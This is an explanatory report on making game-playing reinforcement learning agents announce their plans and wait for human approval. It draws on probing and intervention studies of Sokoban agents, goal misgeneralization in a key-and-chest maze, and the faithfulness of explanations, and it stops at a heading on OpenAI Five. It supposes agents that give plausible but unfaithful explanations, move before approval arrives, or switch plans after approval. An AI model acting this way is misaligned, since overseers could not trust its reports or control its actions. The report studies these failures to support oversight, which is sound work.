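# Getting a game-playing agent to explain its plan and ask before it acts

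## What the agent is asked to do, and what would count as success

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Programmers can write its rules by hand, but many agents learn by reinforcement learning. The program plays a great many games and receives a number called the reward when it does well, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. An agent trained this way can play very well without ever having described what it is doing. Asking it to explain its plan adds a second task. Before it moves, the agent should state the subgoals it is about to pursue, then wait until a person approves them.

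Part of this was already a research aim, called explainable agency. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) asked for agents that give their reasons for choosing one plan over another, report what they did, and account for departures from the plan, all in terms people use. They assumed agents that plan by explicit search, and mostly had in mind a debriefing after the mission. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) continues this line of work, proposing robots whose high-level decisions come from a symbolic program that chooses among a set of plans. Much of the difficulty arises because a neural network that has learned from reward usually lacks the written, symbolic plans that such a robot has from the start.

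### A small game with a key and a door

This report uses DoorKey, a simple grid game, as its example throughout. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes a layout in which a wall divides a square into two rooms. The agent starts in the first room, which also contains a key. A locked door leads to the second room, which contains a goal tile. The positions change with each episode (one full play of the game), so the agent can't rely on memorising a list of moves.

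In a public version of the game, documented in Farama's *Door Key*, the agent observes a 7-by-7 patch of tiles at each step, with three numbers per tile for the kind of object, its colour and its state, plus the direction the agent faces. Two of the seven actions are unused. The other five are turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up an object, and toggling an object such as the door. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that uses half its allowed steps earns 0.55. An agent that fails gets zero. There is no reward for any step before the goal, including picking up the key and unlocking the door (*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

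The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action is the policy. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies twenty steps ahead counts for about 0.82 now. This is how a payment at the very end of the game can shape the first step towards the key.

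In the second task, the agent appears in the first room and must announce what it will do before it takes a step: "I will fetch the key, then open the door; may I?" It must then stand still until somebody answers. Fetching the key and opening the door are subgoals, which are intermediate results on the way to winning. The plan is the sequence of future actions that leads to them, provided that the agent represents this sequence in advance and that the sequence influences what it does.

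One weakness of the plain game as a test is that only one order of subgoals can win, so anyone who knows the rules could write the agent's sentence for it. The observation also includes a fixed mission text, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", which an agent could repeat. In a variant with a red key and a blue key, each with its own door, and with either door leading to the goal, the person would learn something from the announcement that they couldn't work out from the rules. They might also have a reason to refuse, perhaps because another player needs the red key.

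### Four places where a plan could be

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three tests for whether an agent has a plan. The agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. The tests do not specify where in the agent the plan is.

A plan is easiest to find in an explicit planner, an agent that uses a model of the game to simulate possible futures before it acts. MuZero, one of the agents that Chung and colleagues study, runs many imagined sequences of moves through a model it has learned, then takes the action that the search visited most often. An observer can inspect the search and see an imagined walk to the blue key. This plan is still provisional because MuZero searches afresh at every step, and Chung and colleagues warn that the next search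 may lead to different actions from those in the most-visited sequence.

A model-free agent has no such simulator, since it learns from reward without anyone giving or teaching it a separate model of the game. Any plan it has must be in its hidden state, the numbers inside the network between input and output. Bush and colleagues report evidence of plans in the hidden state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

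Language models can also play games, and they can write out a plan before they move. People can read this reasoning text, called the chain of thought, without decoding it, but the moves may not depend on it.

The agent may also have no plan at all. Three rules are enough to solve DoorKey: if the key is on the floor, go to it and pick it up; if the key is in hand, go to the door and open it; if the door is open, go to the goal. An agent following these rules would react to each situation without representing the next one. Chung and colleagues classify agents trained with IMPALA, a standard algorithm, as non-planning, and note that such agents typically play badly where planning matters. But in a game as easy as DoorKey, a reactive agent could match a planner move for move, so watching an agent win doesn't show whether it plans.

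### Five conditions for success

Suppose the person answers yes to "red key, then red door". That answer can settle what happens next only if five conditions hold, each of which can fail in its own way. In the order a designer would meet them, the first is that the agent has a plan, and the second is that someone, or some tool, can get at it. Third, the sentence must describe that plan. Fourth, the person must understand enough to be able to say no. Fifth, the agent must wait for the answer and then keep to what the person approved.

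1. The agent has a plan in advance. Take the reactive agent above and attach a program that prints "I will fetch the key, then open the door; may I?" at the start of every game. The sentence comes true each time. But in the two-key game the person may answer "take the blue one", and there is no plan in the agent for that answer to change.

2. A person or a tool can read the plan. The agent may settle on the red key at the first step, and the choice may exist only as a pattern across thousands of numbers. If nobody knows which pattern stands for "red key first", the person learns of the plan when the agent picks up the key.

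3. The words match the plan. Imagine a separate network that turns hidden states into sentences, trained mostly on games in which the agent took the red key. It could announce red out of habit while the agent's plan is blue. The sentence would still be fluent, and the person would have approved something that was never going to happen.

4. The person can judge the plan. A printout of forty turns and forward steps might be perfectly accurate and tell the person nothing. "I will win the game" is too coarse in the other direction. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) lists, among the reasons for making systems explainable, that people can then decide whether to accept a decision. Here that means naming the key, and perhaps also mentioning that nobody else will be able to use it afterwards.

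5. The agent waits, and then does what the person approved. It might set off towards the red key while the question is still on the screen. Or it might wait politely, receive a yes for red, search again two steps later and switch to blue because blue now looks quicker.

A system can announce what an agent will do and wait for approval even if the agent has no plan. Suppose a reactive agent always heads for the nearer key, a program names that key, and a lock stops all movement until the person agrees. Somebody who only wants to protect the red key might be content with this. However, the announcement is a forecast that holds only while the situation stays the same. If another player moves the keys after the approval, the agent will go for whichever is now nearer, regardless of which key the person approved.

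### Why training for reward supplies none of them

The return Gₜ is a sum of rewards, and each reward depends only on the state of the game and the action taken. Agents that make the same moves therefore get the same return, even if one has a plan that a person could read, another has a plan in an indecipherable code, and a third has no plan at all. Training may well produce planning where planning wins more games, as evidence from Sokoban suggests, but making the plan readable to others doesn't increase the return.

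None of DoorKey's seven actions lets the agent ask a question, so a designer would have to add one. Ordinary training would then discourage the agent from using it, because the reward falls with every step. If the game allows 100 steps and waiting for an answer uses ten of them, asking lowers the reward by 0.09, out of a possible reward of about 1. The designer could stop counting steps while the agent waits, which would remove the penalty but still give the agent no reason to ask.

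Rewarding the subgoals directly makes the reward less sparse. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) introduces a version of DoorKey that gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and small rewards for moving closer to the current target. But an agent can reach the key without having represented it as a subgoal or told anyone about it.

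An observer also cannot work out the agent's subgoals from the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. At test time the researchers reversed the ratio, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the detours to collect them would lower its discounted return. The agent had apparently learned to treat keys as worth collecting in themselves.

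The announcement "I will fetch the key" would be true whether the agent is after the chest or after keys, and on most training levels the two kinds of agent behave alike. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze, treats the two goals as roughly indistinguishable on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and as mostly distinguishable on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Behaviour on unusual levels therefore helps to identify the goal but doesn't settle it. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives might explain what their agents did. In another of their games, an agent that seemed to have learned "move right" might have been heading for a particular kind of wall, and they needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

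### Probes and interventions

If neither the reward nor the moves reveal a silent agent's plan, researchers have to look for it inside the agent's network. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, describes a model f that turns an input x into an output, with fₗ(x) as its internal representation at layer l. The probe takes fₗ(x) and predicts some property z.

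To apply this recipe to the two-key game, a researcher would let the agent play a few thousand games and save its hidden state at the first step of each. After each game, they would label the saved state with the colour of the key the agent picked up first. They would then train the probe on these pairs and test it on new games. Suppose the probe predicts the right colour 90% of the time.

Whether 90% is a lot depends on what else could have produced it. If the agent usually takes the nearer key, a classifier that sees only the screen might do almost as well, and the hidden state would then add little. Bush and colleagues test for this by training baseline probes on the raw observation. Belinkov describes two other checks: training the same probe on a randomised copy of the network, and scrambling the labels to find out how much the probe can achieve by memorising.

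If the probe passes, it shows that the information is in the agent's hidden state, but not that the agent uses it. Researchers train the probe separately, after the agent's own training is over, and it plays no part in the agent's choice of action. A network can carry information that its later layers ignore, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives "leftover" information from earlier processing as an example. In DoorKey, the layers that process the picture might register the colour of every object, while the layers that choose the move respond only to distance.

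There is experimental evidence that probes can find information a model doesn't use. Belinkov recounts work by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a property was useless for the model's task and found that probes could still learn to predict that property from the model. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's representations and found that removing ones probes had easily detected could do little damage to the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, altered representations along the lines a probe suggested, saw the model improve on sentences designed to test the grammar in question, and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Still, *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available information and causal use as well established.

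Giulianelli's and Elazar's experiments are interventions: deliberate changes to the hidden state, made to see whether behaviour changes too. A linear probe supplies a convenient tool for this, since it learns a direction w in the hidden state for each possible answer. To suggest "blue key" to the agent, an experimenter adds that direction to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + w(blue)

and lets the game run on. If an agent that was about to fetch the red key now fetches the blue one, the hidden state carries a colour that matters for the moves. A hard enough push in any direction might upset the agent's play, so Bush and colleagues, who used this method in Sokoban, compared their pushes with random ones of similar size. The same logic applies to a language model's written reasoning. There the experimenter changes "red" to "blue" in the text and watches where the agent goes.

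Probing is limited even when an intervention succeeds, because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A researcher who probes only for the colour of the key won't find a plan to block the corridor. A probe's failure to find a plan also doesn't show that there is none, since the probe may have been too simple to detect it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

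An agent can announce a convincing plan that doesn't reflect how it chose its action, and the person at the screen will find this hard to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. That seems right for an approval request, because a garbled announcement at least prompts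 the person to say no.

On their view, human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Langley and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the evaluation to centre on human judgements, including ratings of clarity and trust. Both kinds of measurement are useful here, but for different conditions. Asking people is a reasonable way to find out whether they can judge a plan, but a poor way to find out whether the explanation matches it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticizes most evaluations of language models' explanations of themselves for still concentrating on plausibility rather than faithfulness.

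In a game, one easy check is to compare the agent's announcement with what it then does. An agent that announces the red key and takes the blue one has failed, but one that takes the red key may have passed by luck, or because red was nearer and any observer would have guessed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation, and that this means comparing what the explanation predicts with the model's behaviour under intervention. In the two-key game, that would mean changing the part of the hidden state that seems to hold the choice of key, and seeing whether the announcement and the moves both switch to blue.

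We probably can't expect explanations to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so must diverge from it somewhere, and they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and inputs. For an approval request, it is fairly clear what this means. If the person cares which key the agent takes, the request must state the key's colour correctly but can be vague about the route.

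## Reading the plan of an agent that cannot speak: Sokoban

Some kinds of agent have plans that are much easier to read than those of other kinds, so a designer who wants to know an agent's plan before it moves has to choose the kind of agent before training starts. Chung and colleagues measured the difference by training four agents on the same game and testing how well an observer could predict each agent's next moves, first from the screen alone and then with access to the agent's internal computations.

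The agent played a version of Sokoban in which the player has to push four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level is lost. Most levels can't be won by going for the nearest box each time, and many have several solutions, so an observer can't tell from the rules alone what the agent will do.

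Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, are explicit planners. MuZero searches its learned model with a procedure its programmers wrote, while Thinker learns how to try out moves in its model. The third is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a model-free agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It plays Sokoban well, and better with extra time to compute, which led them to argue that it plans. IMPALA served as the agent that doesn't plan.

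### Forecasting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues trained a separate network, the predictor, for each agent on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others. The predictor forecast the agent's next five moves, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. Its forecasts for MuZero were correct 40% of the time when it received only the board and the agent's current move, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount, while the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement.

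The hidden state of IMPALA, an agent without plans, also improves forecasts, so better forecasts don't show that DRC has a plan. Chung and colleagues point out that the agent's network may simply have turned the picture into a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from.

How good is 87% for an approval request? Suppose the agent announces its next five moves, waits for a yes, plays them and then announces five more. A level of fifty moves needs ten announcements. If each is correct with probability 0.87, independently of the others, the probability that all ten are correct is

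0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

So in about three levels out of four, the person would at some point approve moves that the agent then didn't make. A thirty-move level needs six announcements, and all six would be correct about 43% of the time. Without MuZero's plan, the predictor was 40% accurate, so it would make ten correct forecasts in a row in about one level out of ten thousand.

The independence assumption is doubtful because errors probably cluster in confusing positions. If they do, more levels would be free of errors than calculated. The scoring is also harsh, since a forecast fails if the agent walks round a pillar on the left instead of the right, even if the same box ends up on the same target. A person who approves subgoals might not care which route the agent takes. Chung and colleagues scored individual moves, so we can't tell from their figures how often an announcement such as "the top box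 goes to the left target" would be correct.

### The marked square

In a second test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square in each level blue, without changing how it behaved. The predictor had to determine whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps. A bystander might similarly want to know whether the agent is about to walk through a particular spot.

The explicit planners' plans made these forecasts much better. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all, probably because the blue paint never affected the reward and the agents could ignore it. An agent may therefore not represent what a person asks about. In the two-key game, for example, another player might leave something on a tile and want to know whether the agent will step on it. If that tile never mattered in training, the hidden state may contain nothing about it for a tool to find.

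The researchers gave the explicit planners an advantage here. While training the world models, they penalized any difference between the predicted picture and the real one, so a model had to keep track of everything on the screen, including things that earned no reward. The models' predictions could then show the blue square, even though nothing in the training indicated that it would be the subject of a question. The penalty didn't make the agents play worse, but it does require a model with enough capacity. When the researchers used a much smaller model, the blue square disappeared from its predicted pictures.

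Chung and colleagues also forecast agents' behavior without reading their hidden state. They trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor a record of what happened. When the world model was accurate, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans in both tests.

They then made the models less accurate in three ways: by shrinking the network, by having the game ignore the agent's action a quarter of the time, and by displaying the character up to one square from its true position. Forecasts of moves generally worsened more when they came from simulation than when they came from an explicit planner's plan. A planner can still make and follow a plan based on a faulty model, but an agent in a faulty simulation may meet positions unlike any it saw in training and act differently than it would in the real game.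 The results for the blue square were mixed.

Simulation works equally well for a reactive agent, though, so an accurate forecast doesn't mean the agent has a plan that the person's answer could change.

A designer with a free choice should therefore probably use an explicit planner and train its model on the whole picture. But there are reasons to use a model-free agent like DRC instead. In these experiments DRC took about two days to train on one graphics processor, while MuZero took about seven, and Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban. So it is useful to know how much of a plan can be recovered from such an agent.

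### Two facts about every square

The DRC agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers. Each layer keeps a memory, called the cell state, which has the same layout as the board and holds 32 numbers for each of the 8 × 8 squares. The network updates this memory three times before each move. The researchers call each update a tick.

To look for a plan in these numbers, Bush and colleagues first had to guess what form it would take. They guessed that the agent would store it square by square, as two facts:

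- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later in the game, and if so, from which direction it will come the next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later in the game, and if so, which way it will push the next one.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, and the agent plans to push it straight there. The box's square and the two squares after it then have the value "right" for box push direction, and the target has "never". Drawing each direction as an arrow gives a line from the box to the target, which shows both the subgoal and the route.

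Nobody can know the correct values until the game is over, so the researchers let the agent finish 3,000 games and then worked out what each square's values had been at every step. They trained linear probes on this record and tested them on 1,000 further games. For a single square, the probe takes the 32 numbers stored there, written as g, and computes a score for each value k:

lₖ = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of 32 weights the probe learned for the value k, and the probe outputs the value with the highest score. Bush and colleagues call this a 1×1 probe because its input is the memory of only one square. With five values it has 160 weights, far too few for the probe to learn to play Sokoban by itself.

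The researchers compared probes that received the cell state with probes that received the raw board. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which falls when a probe misses real cases or reports false ones, and averaged it over the five values with equal weight. The cell-state probes did far better than the raw-board probes at all three layers.

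They also tried 3×3 probes, which take the eight neighbouring squares as input too. The wider input helped the raw-board probes a lot and the cell-state probes hardly at all, as we would expect if the agent stores the facts about each square at that square. The comparison serves its purpose, which was to establish whether the agent or the probe did the predicting. But the raw board is a weak baseline, since a linear probe given one square of it has little information about routes.

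When the researchers drew the probe's answers for a whole board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The drawings usually contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The agent's own walking route had more mistakes than the boxes' routes, but these mistakes had almost always disappeared a few moves later. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent first works out where the boxes should go and then plans its own route.

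These probes also cast some doubt on the result for the blue square. Agent approach direction shows whether the agent will step on a given square, though not how soon. A tool could find the blue square on the screen, look up the arrow for that location and answer most of the bystander's question, even if the agent never represented the colour. The earlier test may therefore have failed partly because of the predictor, or because of shorter training, since Chung and colleagues trained their DRC on 25 million moves and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million. An agent doesn't always have to represent a person's question, as long as someone can rephrase it in terms of what the agent does represent.

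### Plans that change before the first move

By Bush and colleagues' definition, planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. Their evidence that it does comes mostly from watching the arrows change. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box to a target by the shortest route, down a corridor. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have gotten behind it for the next push or reached another box on the far side. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One box couldn't reach any other target, and the arrows for the other box soon shifted to a free target.

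The researchers designed these levels by hand and selected the examples, so the examples show what the agent can do but not how often it does it. A measurement over 1,000 games supports the examples. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each game, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, and ran the probe after each tick. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched what the agent eventually did more and more closely.

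DRC agents also find ways to get this extra time themselves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually starting within the first five steps, even though every step reduced its reward. At the start of a circle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in games where the agent wasn't circling. The plan also improved faster during circles. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, so the agent had apparently been circling to gain time to plan.

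The researchers also trained versions of the agent that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling. This may be encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to pause, although these agents paused to do their own computation and had no incentive to take input from people.

Because the agent revises its plan, a person may approve one plan and the agent may then follow another. If a tool reads the plan at the first tick, the person may be asked about a corridor route that the agent will have dropped before it moves. The plan may also change while the person is deciding, if the program keeps feeding the same picture to the network and so keeps it computing. The extra time mostly helps the agent's play. With six steps of thinking, it solved 6.9% of levels that it would otherwise have failed,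 and failed 2.2% that it would otherwise have solved. It would be sensible to let the agent think first, then read the plan, and then freeze the hidden state until the answer arrives. Alternatively, the tool could read the plan again just before the agent moves, and ask again if it has changed.

### Changing the plan and watching the agent

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows influence what the agent does. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's weight vectors, wₖ, to the cell state at particular squares. At every step, they added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route. On the square where the long route began, they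 added the vector for the direction that led along it, until the agent had passed that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used random probes as the baseline.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
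| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's own route. This makes the first-layer result for boxes rather weak. But in the third layer, the trained vectors moved the box onto the long route in 81% of levels, compared with 4% for the random ones, which is hard to explain unless the agent uses these numbers to choose its moves. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to fit the long route.

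Bush and colleagues tested the agent at fifty points during its training and found another link between the arrows and planning. Extra thinking time reliably helped the agent solve more levels only once the probes could read both facts well from its final layer.

The intervention test used specially made levels that each gave the agent two clear options. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar test on the hardest levels of a standard Sokoban collection. At individual steps, they altered the hidden state to favour a different direction and checked whether the agent followed it. For box directions, it did so 49% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82% when they counted cases where any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious blunder, such as pushing the box against a wall it would later have to leave. For the agent's own walking direction, the corresponding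 rates were 7% and 21%.

Bush and colleagues also found that when they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan of its own. In principle, a person could use an intervention to say "no, take the other one" to an agent that doesn't understand language. But they would have to keep intervening throughout the game, as Bush and colleagues did on the short route, and check that the agent hadn't returned to its first choice.

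### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe combines many numbers, some of which may only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could often read a DRC agent's plan without a probe. The agent has three layers, each with a hidden state of 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

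They then tested several groups by changing the numbers at 10,000 steps of play to see whether they could make the agent move differently.

| Group | Channels | Content | Moves changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will go | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will walk | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together | – |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The immediate next move | 98.9% |
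| Next move, across the board | 4 | The same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets | – |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | – |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning. Those channels hold only the next move and pass it to the part of the network that produces the action, so changing them controls the agent's next action more than its plan. The relevant scores are those for the movement channels. For boxes, the score is 86.3%, only slightly above the 82.5% that the same group had achieved with a probe. For the agent's walking, the improvement is much larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their including steps when the agent was pushing a box, since the walking channels matter only when it isn't.

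In a second test, the researchers tried to erase the plan. They call the 59 channels in the box, agent and combined groups path channels. They wiped what these channels had carried over from earlier steps and let them recompute their values from a single observation. The share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%. Most of the agent's long-term information therefore seems to be in the path channels, although the 10.5% drop means that the other channels matter too.

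Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could follow how the network's weights build it:

1. *Starting.* When the network processes the picture, it raises the numbers on a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. These are the first pieces of possible paths.
2. *Extending.* Other weights lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They carry a path straight on more strongly than they turn it, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue.
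3. *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, which erases a path that has run into a wall and lets another develop.
4. *Choosing.* Where two paths give different directions for the same square, each weakens the other, and the one with the higher numbers survives.

The researchers also tested the mechanisms for pruning and choosing by disabling each one. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network drew a path straight through the wall. In another level, with two equally good paths, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both paths stayed active.

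The last of these mechanisms is relevant to a disagreement about whether DRC searches. Bush and colleagues thought the changing arrows resembled a search from both ends, with the agent evaluating paths as it went. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, partly because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. Their 2025 results are closer to Bush and colleagues' view, because competing paths exist side by side for a few ticks and the strength of their numbers determines which one the agent takes. A tool that reads the channels too early could therefore show two routes for the same box, and the person would have to wait to learn which one the agent will take.

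The mechanism also shows how easy it is to give a false reason for a plan. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, so "I chose this route because it is the shortest" would sound right. But the network's path numbers don't record a path's length. A shorter path normally wins because it is complete sooner. In one test the researchers planted two unfinished paths in the hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter. In both cases, someone could have announced the route accurately, but its length would have been the wrong reason to give.

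The 21 channels without a label are one sign that the account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful to the agent, but they also list behaviour they can't explain. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it picks in ways that wouldn't improve its play. But the main structure doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. They found the same kinds of path channels and the same way of extending paths in four other DRC agents they trained separately.

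### How far ahead the plan reaches, and in what order

In the 2024 paper, the probe for box directions identified at least 90% of box moves fifty steps before they happened. This figure can't be compared directly with the 87% for MuZero, because it counts each box move separately, while Chung and colleagues required five consecutive moves to be correct. The 2024 paper also left out the first five steps of every game because the plan was still forming, although those are the steps when a person would most want to see it.

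The 2025 paper suggests how one square can hold information about such different times. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover about ten to fifty steps ahead. If one box will be pushed right across a square and another will later be pushed down across it, the second push is stored in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then moves to a short-term one. A probe for the next push off each square would detect only the first.

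Even a perfect set of arrows leaves out something that matters for approval. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out in an appendix to the 2024 paper, the box directions don't say in which order the agent will move the boxes. They trained two other probes that come closer to what a person would call the next subgoal, one for the box that the agent will move next and one for the target that it will fill next. These were harder to read:

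| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Moves changed, on average | Moves changed, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The hidden state contains some information about the next box and the next target, but altering that information rarely changes what the agent does. Perhaps the agent has no separate record of its next subgoal, and the next box just depends on the routes and the agent's position. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this. Its list of unexplained behaviour includes the agent's habit of pushing one box part of the way, turning to a second and then returning to the first, and the researchers can't say how or when the agent switches.

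In the two-key game, this would be like having a reliable map of where the agent will walk but being unsure whether it will fetch the red key before the blue one. A person might be able to work out the order from the map, but a tool that outputs "first the red key, then the red door" would be stating an order that nobody had read with confidence from the agent. A later section covers the further problem of turning the map into a sentence.

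### Why Sokoban is a favourable case

The DRC agent in the 2024 paper is tiny, with about 1.29 million parameters, and in the 2025 paper the researchers could go through every channel of such an agent by hand. That would be impractical for a network with many thousands of channels. Their partial substitute is a program that labels a channel by how well the channel predicts later moves. The program reached an F1 score of 73.7% against the researchers' own labels for the box and agent channels.

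In Sokoban, the agent also sees the whole board, no other player interferes, and each move has a predictable result, so the agent can follow a fifty-step plan without having to change it. In DoorKey, by contrast, the agent sees only part of the board, and in a version with other players, someone might move the key.

The layout of DRC's hidden state also helped. DRC processes every square in the same way and stores the results in a grid of the same shape as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for facts about a given square. The match isn't exact, and in the 2025 paper they had to correct for channels that were shifted by a square or two. Most networks don't have this layout. The 2024 paper reports that a probe could also read box directions, with an F1 score of 84.5%, from a different kind of network that has no memory from one step to the next, but that network processes the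 board as a grid too. DoorKey would be more awkward because the agent's view moves with it, so the same place in its view is a different tile after each step.

Finally, the researchers guessed correctly what to look for. Sokoban is about pushing boxes along paths, so it was natural to look for which way the next box will leave a square. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into simpler features without anyone naming them beforehand. Their examples include features for targets, solved targets and the agent's next move, but not routes of many steps, although the probes had found such routes in the network. In a game such as Dota 2, where a plan might concern a tower, an opponent or a fight several minutes away, the right guess is less obvious.

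## Reading subgoals in Dota 2 and chess

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a fixed map and try to break into each other's base, with towers guarding the routes. An average game lasts about forty minutes and takes thousands of actions. A person who wanted to approve the agent's plan would therefore need to hear its objectives, such as destroying the tower in the middle of the map, before the attack began.

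OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, played the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Five networks control its five heroes. They are model-free and learned by playing against current and earlier versions of themselves, without a list of subgoals. Each network is an LSTM, so its hidden state serves as a memory from one step to the next. OpenAI took the strategies that emerged as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce long-term planning. The discount factor at least favoured long-term play, since a reward fourteen minutes ahead still counted for more than a third of its value.

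Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for these plans in the hidden state. They reasoned that this memory was one of the few things that could keep a hero's actions consistent over long periods, so it should contain information about what the hero would do later.

### Forecasting the fall of a tower

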